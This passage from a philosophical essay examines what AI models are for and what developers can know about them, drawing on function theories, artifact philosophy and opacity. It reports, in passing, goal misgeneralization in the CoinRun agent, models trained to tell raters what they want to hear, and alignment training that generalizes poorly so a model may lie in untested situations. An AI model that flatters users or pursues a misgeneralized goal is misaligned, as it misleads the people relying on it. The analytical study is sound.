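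Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious than Goldstein and Levinstein. They write that people widely accept that models go through something like learning, but that it is "less clear" whether models go through the relevant kind of selection. They suggest that models do so at least as much as other artifacts, because making an AI system involves so many design choices. This claim is safer, but if the developer's choices are part of the selection, then a claim about what the process selected for is partly a claim about what the developer was choosing for.

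Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept a strange consequence of the theory. Suppose someone filled an untrained network with random weights that happened to match those of a fully trained chat assistant exactly. This "Swamp LLM" would give the same answers as the assistant, but it would have no functions, and there would be no objective basis for calling some of its answers successes and others failures. Even brief fine-tuning would start to give it functions.

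The coincidence will never happen, but the case shows how much the theory depends on records. Two files could be identical even though only one contains a network that is supposed to do something, and nobody could tell which one by examining the weights.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

If training confers functions, the obvious candidate for a language model's function is predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), since the first and longest stage of training optimizes for that. The common description of a language model as "just" a next-token predictor is fair as an account of its mechanism, but it is a much stronger claim when applied to its function. It then implies that a model that gives dangerous medical advice in predictable English is doing exactly what it is supposed to do.

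Grzankowski and colleagues ask why anyone who reduces a model to something simpler should stop at token prediction. The computer only does arithmetic, so you could equally say that the model is just a number cruncher. They think nobody says this because training shaped the arithmetic to predict tokens. If so, the model's function depends on what developers optimized it for, and after pretraining they usually go on to optimize it for answering questions, giving advice and being agreeable.

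Grzankowski and colleagues compare two household products, Play-Doh and WD-40. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner. After children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colors and molds to make it a better toy, so now it is a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to lubricate better. They conclude that WD-40 is still "just a water displacer," and that a model with post-training is like Play-Doh.

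This test is stricter than the ICE theory's, under which the hotel manager's tested plan justified her in calling complaint-sorting one of the model's functions. By the Play-Doh test, complaint-sorting is only a use she has found for the model, like using WD-40 on a hinge, at least until somebody trains the model to sort complaints better. The test also implies that a base model, which has had only pretraining, might be just a next-token predictor.

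Grzankowski and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't depend on post-training. They compare a system trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the first can tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. The explanation has to include the network of associations each system has learned. They liken the token view to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which treated genes as the only units of selection and left too much about whole organisms unexplained. Their argument seems right about explanation, but it is closer to Cummins's account of function than to Millikan's, since it identifies what the associations contribute to a good answer without showing that the system is supposed to give one.

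Coelho Mollo and Millière keep token prediction as a function of the model, which they call its proximate function, and add ultimate functions. These are broader things the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately, roughly as a heart moves blood by contracting. A model can succeed at its proximate function and still fail at an ultimate one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that models have ultimate functions of this kind. The first concerns post-training, in which human raters reward answers for being true, among other things. The raters' standard depends on the facts, so the process selects for states that help the model get facts right. The second concerns pretraining and covers only limited domains. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the rules or the board.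 It learned to predict legal moves, and classifiers trained on its internal activity could identify what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7 percent. They think that learning the rules was the most efficient way to predict the next move. If so, training kept what the network had learned about the game because it improved prediction, and the network acquired the function of predicting legal moves from token prediction alone.

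Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects to the first argument. He finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a system's states are about the world, when it isn't why today's models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having a function are separate matters. They seem to be right, since adding colors to Play-Doh was a marginal procedure too. But most of the patterns inside a model probably date from pretraining, so it is easier to believe that fine-tuning gave the whole model a new function than that it gave one to every part that helps the model perform it.

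Cojocariu (2026) raises a more general objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms without language, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its force for systems selected for linguistic adequacy. The objection applies to claims about what a model's states represent. Models may still have a function, but the objection suggests that this function is to produce adequate language.

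Williams gives an example of why it matters in practice which of these functions a model has. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a short while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that hasn't been retrained still gives Warsaw as the capital. It has succeeded as a token predictor, because "Warsaw" is still how most people would finish the sentence, but it has failed as a source of facts. Williams argues that pretraining stabilizes only the tendency to give the likely continuation, since a false but likely continuation would have done just as well. Post-training is different, because raters judge answers partly by their meaning.

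Even post-training selects for truth only indirectly. Williams describes the usual method, in which people compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the model to get high scores from that network. Raters can check some facts, such as the capital of Poland, but not everything. If the true answer was always the one that pleased the raters during training, it's hard to say whether the process selected for truth or for pleasing raters. Goldstein and Levinstein, who defend the view of training as selection, also say that models are trained "to tell people what they want to hear."

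### Coins and flies

The video game CoinRun illustrates this difficulty clearly. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past pits and monsters to reach a coin. The game generates each level afresh, but always puts the coin at the far right. In a 2022 paper on what they call goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues took an agent trained on such levels and moved the coin. The agent still avoided the pits and monsters skillfully, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

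The agent's function could be to reach coins or to go right. During training, an agent that headed for the coin and one that headed for the right-hand end would have made the same moves and earned the same reward on every level, so the reward never favored either policy. If the network ended up going right, it probably did so because going right is easier to learn, which has nothing to do with selection for an effect.

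Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades, using the example of a frog that snaps its tongue at small dark things flying past. In the frog's natural surroundings these are mostly flies, but it will also snap at a pellet. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the behavior is for catching food, but not if it is for catching small dark moving things.

Theorists who agree about an animal's evolutionary history still disagree about the function of its traits. According to Williams, Shea looks for the property that explains why the frog's habit of catching small dark things lasted. It lasted only because those things tended to be nutritious, so the frog fails when it catches something that isn't. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Neander looks at what a toad's perceptual state responds to. Evolution favored toads with a state that "small, dark, moving" objects reliably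 produce, so the state represents such objects.

Shea's method gives a fairly clear answer for CoinRun. The game rewards touching the coin but not the wall. Without the coins, running right would have brought no reward and training would not have reinforced it. So running right lasted because it led to coins, and an agent that runs past a coin has failed at what it is supposed to do. Following Neander, one would ask what the agent's internal states respond to, which could well be the layout of the level. The agent may never have had a mechanism that responded to coins in the right way, in which case training can't have selected one.

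Unlike biologists, game designers can rerun the history with a change. Suppose they move the coin in 2 levels out of every 100. An agent that looks for coins can still earn the reward on all 100 levels, while one that always goes right will miss it on one or two, so selection can now favor the agent that looks for coins. When Langosco and colleagues mixed in a small share of such levels, the resulting agents missed the coin less often. But these were new agents with new histories, so the original agent's function remains as uncertain as before. The experiment only shows how to train an agent whose function is more clearly to get coins.

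### Training for character

Developers who train a model to have a good character face the same ambiguity on a larger scale. They want it to be honest everywhere, but they can reward honesty only in the situations they think of. Throughout training, "be honest" and "be honest in conversations like these" may lead to the same replies.

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model on cases similar to those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its results on that test but not on separate audits of its behavior. That looks like an agent that has learned to go right instead of learning the intended goal. Training on chats in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas also improved its test results, even though the chats looked nothing like the test. Training on documents about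 Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well helped too.

So some kinds of training do carry over to very different situations. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic did this training itself and has little reason to understate its success.

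Results like these are good evidence about which disposition training produced, but weaker evidence about function. If a model lies in a situation its training never covered, it may have failed at its function of honesty, or its function may only ever have been honesty in ordinary chats. Shea's method would decide between these by looking at what earned the reward. If the raters valued honesty as such, there is a case for the broader function even when the model doesn't fulfill it.

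### Parts that nobody intended

A third approach sets aside what training selected for. *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, a 2024 paper by Hurshman, argues that the components of opaque neural networks lack functions derived from intention, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about what the components do. This conclusion is hard to avoid if intending to use a part for something requires some idea of what the part does. When Lucie, the rejected mortgage applicant, asks what the number 13,483, put out by a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit, indicates about her, the bank tells her that the question doesn't really have an answer.

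*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of this mechanism, but they intended the concrete to survive in the sea. According to the abstract, the minerals had the function of forming those structures because the structures contributed to that purpose.

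The abstract turns this into a two-level definition. An AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its deployment function, even if developers trained it only to predict tokens. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function. If one group of neurons in SmartCredit tracks missed payments, and this helps the bank score applicants, then tracking missed payments is their function, even though nobody at the bank knows about them.

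This resembles Cummins's account, except that which capacity of the system counts depends on people's purposes. The abstract presents this difference as an advantage, because it means that a component malfunctions when it stops making its usual contribution. On Cummins's account, the component would merely be playing another role. The abstract also claims an advantage over the etiological theory. Researchers who look inside models usually want to predict or fix failures, so they care how a component helps with the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from the tasks that shaped it in training.

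The definition has at least two difficulties. One is the word "characteristic," which the abstract uses for the contribution that a malfunctioning component fails to make. The characteristic contribution of the minerals in Roman concrete is easy to identify, because there are many blocks and the minerals do the same thing in most of them. A network may be the only one of its kind, so there may be no others to compare it with. The best answer is probably that a component's characteristic contribution is the one it usually makes across the millions of inputs it operates on.

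The other is that "design, deploy or use" covers many people. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, and a lonely user talks to it mainly for reassurance. The chatbot then has both deployment functions. A component that makes it agree with whatever the user says serves the user's purpose but interferes with the company's. The abstract's definition doesn't rank the two purposes, so anyone who calls the component faulty has to say whose purpose they mean.

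CoinRun raises the same difficulty. If someone trains the agent to collect coins, then collecting coins is its deployment function, and it fails when it runs past one. This answer is much simpler than the one the etiological theory gives. But Langosco and colleagues used their agent to show how a system can keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal, and relative to that use, an agent that ran past the coin was working as it should.

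### Who could know the function

On the etiological theory, you find out what a model is for by studying how it came about. That requires knowing the training data, the rule for scoring outputs, the order of the stages, and which features always occurred together in training and which sometimes occurred separately. The developer usually has far more of this information than anyone else because it keeps the records, but an auditor with complete copies could reach the same conclusion. The developer's knowledge also has gaps. No one has read all the pretraining text, and the company may not know why its raters preferred one answer to another.

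Complete records might not settle a system's function either. CoinRun's whole training history can be described briefly, yet philosophers could still disagree about whether the agent's function is to get coins. If Shea's approach is right, anyone who can read the game's scoring rule knows the answer. But there is nothing further for the developer to know if selection doesn't determine the function.

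Preston's version of the theory also requires commercial evidence, since it depends on why companies kept making assistants. A business historian with access to sales figures and internal memos might be better placed to judge this than the engineers who trained the assistants.

The evidence for causal roles is experimental. In the Othello case, researchers altered the internal states that seemed to represent the board, and the network's choice of moves changed accordingly, which is good evidence that the network was using those states. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run such experiments, so when a developer publishes its weights, outsiders can study causal roles about as well as the developer can. Otherwise, they depend on whatever access the developer gives them.

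Different people may know different deployment functions of the same system. A developer knows what it designed the system to do, and a hotel manager knows what she uses it for, which the developer may never hear about. Knowing these functions doesn't tell either of them what any component is for. Similarly, the Romans were the authorities on the purpose of their concrete, but only modern scientists discovered what the minerals in it were doing.

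Someone who downloads undocumented weights could therefore learn a good deal about what the model's parts do, and could give the whole model a deployment function by using it. On the etiological theory, though, they still wouldn't know what the model was for.

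## Does making a system give knowledge of it?

A carpenter building a chair doesn't have to examine it to know that it's a chair. Makers seem to know some things about their products just because they made them. The philosopher Amie Thomasson makes this idea precise by claiming that the makers of a kind of artifact can't be massively wrong about what that kind is. If that's right, AI developers are guaranteed some knowledge of their systems, but much less than their customers would like them to have.

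### What a maker can't get wrong

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, starts by contrasting artifacts with natural kinds such as gold. What gold is doesn't depend on what we think, so in principle everyone could be wrong that it is the element with atomic number 79. A dollar bill, however, counts as money only because people accept rules about which pieces of paper count. Artifacts resemble dollar bills in this respect, except that making a chair requires only a maker with the right idea, not the agreement of a whole society.

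For strictly defined kinds, such as Peking duck or the double-breasted waistcoat, Thomasson holds that something is a *K* if and only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a *K*. Someone has this intention if and only if she has a substantive concept of what *K*s are, which matches that of any earlier makers, and intends to realize it by giving the object the relevant features. These features don't have to be functions. A person can make a chair purely for show and hope that nobody ever sits on it.

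The concept has to have some content. If an inventor says she is making "a whitzool" and explains that a whitzool is "one of these," she is joking or messing around. The concept also has to be roughly the right one. The psychologist Paul Bloom imagined a madman who makes a tiny pile of dirt and announces that it is a chair. He is satisfied with his work, but he hasn't made a chair.

On this view, makers are protected from error because a *K* exists only if somebody's intention to make a *K* largely succeeded. That intention included a concept of *K*s, and the object largely fits that concept, so the concept can't be mostly wrong about *K*s. In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki (2023) compares the inventor of a new kind, on this view, to a parent naming a child, who can't be mistaken about the child's name.

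The word "largely" allows for bad workmanship. If a potter tries to make a cup and the wheel flings wet clay onto the walls, she hasn't made a cup. If she ends up with a hollow cylinder that has a gap near the base, she may have made a lousy cup that can't hold liquid.

Suppose a company sets out to make a chat assistant, meaning a program that replies to requests in ordinary language, mostly does what people ask, and refuses a few kinds of request. If the company succeeds, most of this description is true of the product, so it can't later discover that it was completely wrong about what chat assistants are.

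### How little this covers

The guarantee covers what it takes to be a *K*, not everything a particular *K* can do. Thomasson says that an artifact's weight, flammability and chemical properties may depend entirely on its material, whatever people believe. A potter can easily be wrong about whether her glaze leaches lead, even if she can't be wrong about what a cup is.

Solís (2025), in *Artifacts' Intention-Essentialism and The Production of Negative and Queer Objects*, gives the example of an ice axe. On views like Thomasson's, it is essentially an ice axe because its maker intended to make one. But an ice axe can also be used to open bottles or to kill, as Ramón Mercader did when he murdered Trotsky. Its physical characteristics make these uses possible, and the maker's concept of an ice axe needn't include them.

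The guarantee also applies only if the maker has succeeded. Suppose a company builds what it calls an AI lie detector, which scores recordings of people's voices, but the scores have nothing to do with lying. If detecting lies is part of what makes something a lie detector, the company has failed to make one, rather than made a bad one. Solís notes that two other philosophers with similar views, Lynne Rudder Baker and Simon Evnine, explicitly require the first example of a new kind to be able to perform its function. So the company can be sure that *if* it has made a lie detector, the product detects lies, but this doesn't help a police force decide whether to buy it.

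Thomasson accepts a version of this point. The philosopher James Nelson imagined that pencils turn out to be alien devices for monitoring people, and that the aliens have created the illusion that we make pencils and write with them. Thomasson replies that the aliens made the pencils and know what they are, so the story doesn't show makers being massively wrong about what they made. But she concludes that nobody can know infallibly that they made something, because we can always imagine a case in which they were fooled.

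The protection is weaker for loosely defined kinds, where makers' ideas of the kind change over time. Bottles once included glass milk bottles and now include plastic baby bottles, and hotel keys are now often plastic cards. For such kinds, Thomasson says only that makers have some privileged knowledge about the products of their own time and tradition. "Chat assistant" is surely a loose kind. Early assistants mostly answered questions, while later ones also operate software on their own, so a developer's idea of an early assistant is a poor guide to later ones.

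It is also unclear who the maker of a large model is. Thomasson counts people who design manufacturing machinery, and even customers who place very specific orders, as makers. But Pearce (2016), in *Collective intentionality and the social status of artifactual kinds*, observes that modern artifacts typically involve many agents. One team at an AI company may filter text, another may run pretraining, and a third may write instructions for raters. The company intended to make an assistant, but perhaps no single employee has a detailed concept of everything that went into it.

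None of this refutes Thomasson, who never claimed that a toaster's inventor would know everything about toasters. The automated part of training doesn't refute her either. *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence* (Juvshik 2021) defends a similar condition, that an artifact of kind *K* must be the successful product of an intention to make a *K*. A company can satisfy that condition even if an algorithm sets every weight. Satisfying it lets the company know what it was trying to make and, if it succeeded, roughly what sort of thing it has.

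### Carabiners and sofas

Some philosophers think that even this modest guarantee is too strong. Hilary Kornblith imagines that the first person to make a carabiner had one use in mind, while everyone who has used carabiners since has had another. In Koslicki's more detailed version, the inventor wanted emergency brass knuckles for self-defense, and everyone else uses carabiners to connect ropes and other gear. The inventor can't settle what carabiners are by insisting, "I know what these things are; after all, I made them."

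Alexander Graham Bell may have first intended the telephone as an aid for people with hearing loss, according to a history that Koslicki repeats. If so, and if the original maker's intention determines what a thing is, then every telephone descended from his design is a hearing aid.

Evnine replies that the later users were makers too, because they created a new kind of artifact, also called a telephone, by deliberately establishing a new practice with the old device. This preserves the principle that makers determine what things are, and it fits the hotel manager who worked out a plan for sorting complaints with a general-purpose model. But it leaves Bell with authority only over a kind of telephone that hardly anybody uses.

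In *Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege*, Verdejo (2014) tries to refute the guarantee with a thought experiment. Caroline lives in a community that has never had sofas, and she thinks of a piece of furniture more comfortable than a bench and bigger than an armchair. After months of secret work, she finishes one, leaves a note on it identifying it as a sofa meant for sitting, and then dies.

In one version of the story, her neighbors believe the note and soon have sofas in front of their televisions. In the other, they decide the note is wrong and the object is a work of art or a religious artifact. They put it in a museum, and a school of artists makes copies, many of which would collapse if anyone sat on them. The community calls these things "sofas," but Verdejo calls them "safos" to avoid confusion.

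Verdejo assumes anti-individualism, the popular view that a person's concepts depend partly on her physical and social surroundings. In the museum version, Caroline's surroundings contain safos but no sofas, so she had the concept of a safo and never that of a sofa. She made the first safo and was wrong about what sort of thing it was.

The natural response is that Caroline made a sofa and her neighbors misunderstood it. Verdejo answers that this denies anti-individualism. Another response is that Caroline can stipulate what her new word means. But if she can ignore everyone else's standards, she can also do so for things she didn't make, so this authority doesn't come from making. A defender could also claim only that Caroline knows the object's shape and materials. Verdejo replies that anyone must know a few such things about an object to think about it at all, so calling this knowledge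 "privileged" adds nothing.

The story is hard to accept because it makes what Caroline was thinking depend partly on a decision other people made after her death. Verdejo calls this a "natural and plausible consequence" of the view, but many readers will find it a good reason to prefer a milder form of anti-individualism, on which Thomasson's guarantee could still hold. The dispute matters less here than it seems to, because it is only about whether Caroline knew what *sort* of thing she had made. Anyone in either community could find out whether it would hold a person's weight by sitting on it.

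### The inventor as another user

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, goes further than Kornblith. Literary critics had long argued that an author's opinion doesn't settle what a poem means, and Dennett applies the same idea to machines. He writes that the inventor is "just another user," whose knowledge of the device's functions is privileged only by circumstance and can be wrong. For example, someone who tries to invent a new kind of alarm clock may make something that is useful at best as a paperweight.

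Dennett recommends asking what a thing would be good at instead of relying on what its inventor says. Divers found the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from ancient Greece, in a shipwreck long after anyone who could explain it had died. Scholars calculated how fast its wheels turned and found that it would have accurately represented the motions of the planets as the Greeks understood them. Dennett takes this as proof that it was a planetarium.

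Judging what a thing is for by what it does best can mislead too. According to Dennett, old-fashioned flatirons are much better as bookends than as irons, at least compared with modern irons. An archaeologist who went only by what they do best might conclude that the Victorians made them as bookends. So the maker's intention is often good evidence of what a thing was for. Dennett doesn't deny this, but he denies that the maker's intention settles the question.

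His point is stronger when the question is what a thing can do. He imagines a bottle with a faded label that might say "for feeling faint" or "for peeling paint." Anyone about to drink from it should find out what the liquid does, whatever its creator intended.

Dennett also considers robots. He says that when a robot does something puzzling, we can ask its designers what they had in mind, but the robot's surroundings may since have reshaped it in ways that the designers never expected and "can no longer decipher." He was thinking of a machine that its designers understood before it changed. Developers of neural networks never have that earlier stage of understanding, because a network starts with random weights and can't do anything useful until training has changed them.

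Everyday life also provides evidence against designers having a special role. In *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, a chapter of *Philosophy and Design*, Houkes (2008) lists creative use, serendipity, unread manuals and unknown designers. People open paint cans with screwdrivers, find products while looking for something else, throw away the instructions, and use spoons without trouble although nobody knows who invented them. If designers had a special role, we might expect users to need them more.

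Houkes argues that the use-plan theory can accommodate all four. For example, a creative user has devised a new plan, and someone who throws away a manual has usually learned the plan from other people. This seems right, but it defends designers as people who devise plans, and devising a plan for an object doesn't imply knowing what else the object can do.

The philosopher Steven Vogel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, claims that people who build anything rely on processes they didn't design and don't fully understand, so that there are "black boxes all the way down." He therefore finds a gap between intention and result in every artifact, and he calls what is in the gap "wildness." His main concern is ecological restoration, where people replant a ruined site so that it will develop on its own, but he thinks that things like ladders have wildness too.

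Vogel is right that no ladder maker designed the way aluminum atoms hold together. But that doesn't mean ladder makers know as little about ladders as developers know about neural networks. Metallurgists have studied aluminum for generations and recorded their results, so a ladder maker can look up an alloy's strength in a table without needing to understand what makes it strong.

### From maker to authority

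With these objections in view, the ordinary reasoning that leads people to trust a maker's word about a product's limits can be set out like this:

1. The developer made the system on purpose.
2. Anyone who makes something on purpose has a substantive concept of it, and the thing must largely fit that concept to be what the maker intended.
3. So, if the developer has succeeded, it knows what sort of thing the system is.
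4. What a thing can and cannot do follows from the features its maker gave it, in a way that the maker can work out.
5. So the developer knows what the system can and cannot do, because the developer made it.
6. Other people can't work this out nearly as well, so the developer has epistemic authority about the system's capabilities and limits.

The first premise is true of every commercial AI system. The second is Thomasson's, and Kornblith and Verdejo dispute it, but a developer could accept much of their criticism and still know roughly what sort of thing it has built. The argument fails at the fourth premise, which Thomasson never asserts.

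The premise is close to true for a ladder, since an engineer can calculate its strength from the design. The maker should still test the ladder because welds vary, but the test mostly confirms the calculation.

A developer chooses a model's architecture, training data, objective and so on. In one sense these choices determine the model's abilities, since training is a very long calculation. But the only general way to learn the result is to run the training and then test the finished model. Developers can predict some things from smaller models, such as the average error on new text, but a low average error is compatible with many different sets of abilities.

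The premise is true if it says only that the maker can find out what the system can do, but then the conclusion no longer follows in the same way. A developer that has tested its model knows about it because of the tests, and anyone else who ran the same tests would know the same things.

### What breeders know

Plant and animal breeders have been in a similar position for thousands of years. In *Seedless Grapes*, Sperber (2007) argues that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions all at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sperber thinks seedless grapes still have the fruit's old biological function of getting animals to eat it and spread the plant, even though they look like pure artifacts because they have lost the seeds with which wild grapes reproduce. People now eat the grapes and spread the vines by growing new ones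 from cuttings.

The developer of a neural network knows it much as a grape breeder knows her vines. The breeder chooses which vines to propagate according to how the fruit turns out. She knows the pedigree, the growing conditions, which crosses failed, and what she was looking for, but she doesn't write the genes or need to know which of them prevent seeds from forming. Similarly, the developer sets up a process that favors certain results but doesn't design what produces them.

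Breeders can get the trait they selected for along with others they didn't. In the 1960s, American breeders released a potato called Lenape that made excellent chips. Growers soon had to stop selling it because it contained unusually high levels of natural toxins. The breeders were right about what the potato was for, but finding the toxins took a chemical analysis, which any competent chemist with samples could have done.

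The comparison with breeding isn't perfect. Grapes had a long biological history before anyone bred them, whereas a model starts from random numbers, although it learns from text with a long human history. Developers also have much finer control than most breeders. They can adjust every weight, make perfect copies, and stop training at any point to examine the model.

On the other hand, people have eaten grapes for millennia, so a new variety is unlikely to surprise anyone much, whereas each generation of AI models may do things that no earlier one did. Sperber thought biotechnology was making it easier for people to impose their intentions on plants and animals, while information technology was producing artifacts that act in ways their creators never intended.

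### What "opaque" means

A developer can open a neural network's file and read every number in it, so it is odd that people often call these networks black boxes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity more usefully in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that matter for knowing whether to accept the result. It is *essentially* opaque if someone with that person's nature could never know them all.

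A rough calculation shows why the second condition applies. A typical network with 100 billion weights does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token it produces, or about 200 billion steps for a single short word. Someone who checked one step every second without a break would need over 6,000 years to check them all.

Humphreys's definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so a model can be less opaque to its developer than to a customer, and less opaque next year than now. It also raises the question of which elements of a process are relevant. You don't need to follow every air molecule to understand why a door slams, and perhaps you don't need to follow every multiplication to understand why a model gave a certain answer.

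Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) helps separate what developers can see from what they can't. *Run transparency* is knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input. If a chat assistant gives a customer a bizarre answer, the developer can look up which version was running and what the customer typed, and can often reproduce all the internal numbers. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Developers have this too, since people wrote or at least checked the program that multiplies the weights.

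Developers mostly lack *functional transparency*, which is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system carries out. ("Functional" here refers to how the system works, not what it is for.) A programmer writing ordinary software usually has the algorithm in mind before writing the code. In a trained network, the code describes how to multiply numbers, and the learned procedure is somewhere in the weights. A developer could therefore know every line of the code without knowing how the model does long division.

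Anders Søgaard makes a different distinction in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), between inference opacity and training opacity. Suppose a model switches to French whenever someone asks about cheese. The model has *inference opacity* if we can't tell from inspecting the trained network how it gets from a question about cheese to a French answer. It has *training opacity* if we can't tell how training produced weights with this habit.

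The developer and an outsider who has downloaded the weights may be equally baffled by the first question. But the developer is better placed to answer the second, because the outsider doesn't know whether the training data included French cheese catalogs.

### What developers really have

Developers have considerable advantages here. Suppose a model correctly answers a very hard chemistry question. The developer can search the training data for the question and its answer. If they are there, the model may have memorized them, and its success is poor evidence that it can do chemistry. An outsider who sees only the answer can't rule out memorization, except by writing new questions and hoping that nothing like them was in the data either.

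The developer also knows the training objective, including any unannounced changes to it. A developer that rewarded short answers for a month has a good explanation for why its model leaves out steps. The developer knows which runs failed and which filters it applied. Engineers who have seen a model behave strangely after a batch of bad data may recognize the same behavior later.

Developers usually save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the sixth checkpoint can't do three-digit multiplication and the seventh can, developers know roughly when the ability appeared and can examine the training between the two. They can also keep a version from before the model learned to refuse certain requests. Testing that version may reveal abilities that the released one doesn't show.

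The developer's most important advantage is probably the power to intervene. To test whether the cheese catalogs cause the French answers, the developer can remove them and train the model again. If the habit disappears, that is much better evidence than inspecting the data could provide. Fully retraining a leading model would cost too much for such a minor question, so developers would normally use a smaller model or repeat only the later stages of training. An outsider who can only chat with the model can't run even these limited tests.

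But these advantages come from access, which a developer can transfer to someone else. A developer could sell its model to a competitor, along with the data, training records, checkpoints and computers, and delete its own copies. At first, the seller's engineers would still know more, because they'd remember things nobody wrote down, such as why they abandoned a training run. Within a few months, the buyer would very likely know more about what the model can do, since only the buyer could run it.

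Lo claims that insiders understand a model no better than outsiders with equal access. The imaginary sale mostly supports this. The exception is the engineers' unwritten experience, which can save an investigator a lot of time. But that experience fades and is lost when employees leave, and much of it concerns how to train models rather than what this one can do. Verdejo's complaint about empty labels applies to the rest of the insiders' knowledge, because there is little point in calling it maker's knowledge if anyone with the same files would have it.

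Most outsiders have nothing close to equal access, though, so a developer can know far more about a model than everyone else even if making it gave the developer no special insight. Customers then have a good reason to listen to the developer, but they would have the same reason to listen to anyone else who had studied the model that closely.

### Knowing that it works

People can know what a thing can do without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They knew it worked because they had seen it work in a great many patients.

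The philosopher Juan Durán has developed this thought into a theory for computers. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), he and Nico Formanek accept that some computations are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, but argue that people can still be justified in believing the results if the process reliably gives correct ones. This is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it.

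Durán and Formanek name several sources of evidence that a computation is reliable. People can check that the program does the mathematics correctly, compare its results with the world, and test whether the results hold when the assumptions vary. They can also look at the record of similar methods, including the failures, and draw on experts' judgment.

Suppose a hospital has used a tumor classifier for two years, during which it flagged 352 of the 400 tumors that doctors confirmed by other means, or 88 percent. The hospital does not know how the network recognizes a tumor, but it has good reason to expect the classifier to flag about that share of tumors. It may even have better reason than the developer, whose test scans came from other hospitals.

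So reliabilism allows for a good deal of knowledge despite opacity. But it doesn't give the developer any special claim to that knowledge, because a track record is equally good evidence whoever collects it.

It also has an old difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Any single result belongs to many processes, and these may not be equally reliable. Suppose that 360 of the hospital's 400 tumors were on scans from its new machines, and the classifier caught 328 of those, about 91 percent. The other 40 were on scans from an old machine, and it caught 24 of those, or 60 percent. For a patient scanned on the old machine, the overall rate of 88 percent overstates the classifier's chance of catching a tumor.

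The hospital can solve this problem by keeping separate counts for the machines. But it could also divide its patients by age, weight, time of day or technician's name, and it would soon have too few tumors in each group to judge the classifier's accuracy. A track record can therefore support the claim that the classifier works without showing where it will stop working. Knowing what the network responds to helps the hospital work out which divisions matter. If the network partly relies on a kind of graininess that only the new machines produce, the hospital should worry about scans from the basement and about the next software update for the new machines.

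### Reading the neurons

Interpretability researchers try to supply this missing knowledge by studying the inside of a trained network. They look at what activates a part of the network, change that part, and see what happens to the output. Developers do this to their own models, which suggests that they did not learn how the models work by making them.

A researcher trying to understand a model might start with single neurons. If a neuron responds mainly to one thing, such as legal contracts, the researcher can label it and monitor when it is active. But a neuron might respond to legal contracts, the color blue and Portuguese verbs, and then the researcher would learn little about what the model was doing from seeing that neuron active.

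Researchers can also look for patterns across many neurons, as they did with Othello-GPT, the network trained only on lists of moves. Although they knew exactly what they had trained it on, they had to examine its internal activity and see what happened when they altered it to find out that it kept track of the board.

The study didn't make the network any simpler, but the researchers understood it better afterward. This counts as a reduction in opacity under Humphreys's definition, which treats opacity as relative to a time.

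Still, researchers mostly learn about parts this way. You can know that one neuron tracks contracts and another tracks dates without knowing whether the model can find a loophole in a lease, because that depends on how thousands of neurons work together. Even a complete list of neurons and what each one does would describe the model's parts more than its abilities.

Nor does reading the neurons require having trained them, so outsiders can do it too when a developer publishes the weights.

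## Capabilities that developers did not anticipate

If making a model doesn't tell its developers what it can do, the finished model should sometimes surprise them. It has done so repeatedly since 2020. But an ability can be unanticipated in at least four senses:

- Nobody predicted it before training, although the developer may have found it soon afterward.
- The developer released the model without having found it.
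- Outsiders found it before the developer did.
- The model could show it only after someone came up with a new way of using the model.

The same ability can fit several of these categories, but the differences still matter. A company that finds hacking skills in its own tests, rather than hearing about them from a customer, can decide what to do before anyone else has the model.

### Step-by-step prompting

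OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. When people asked the model for the answer to a multiplication problem, its answer was usually wrong. According to the writer Gwern, players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon 2, which ran on GPT-3, and some early customers discovered in July 2020 that the model could solve problems it had been failing if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time.

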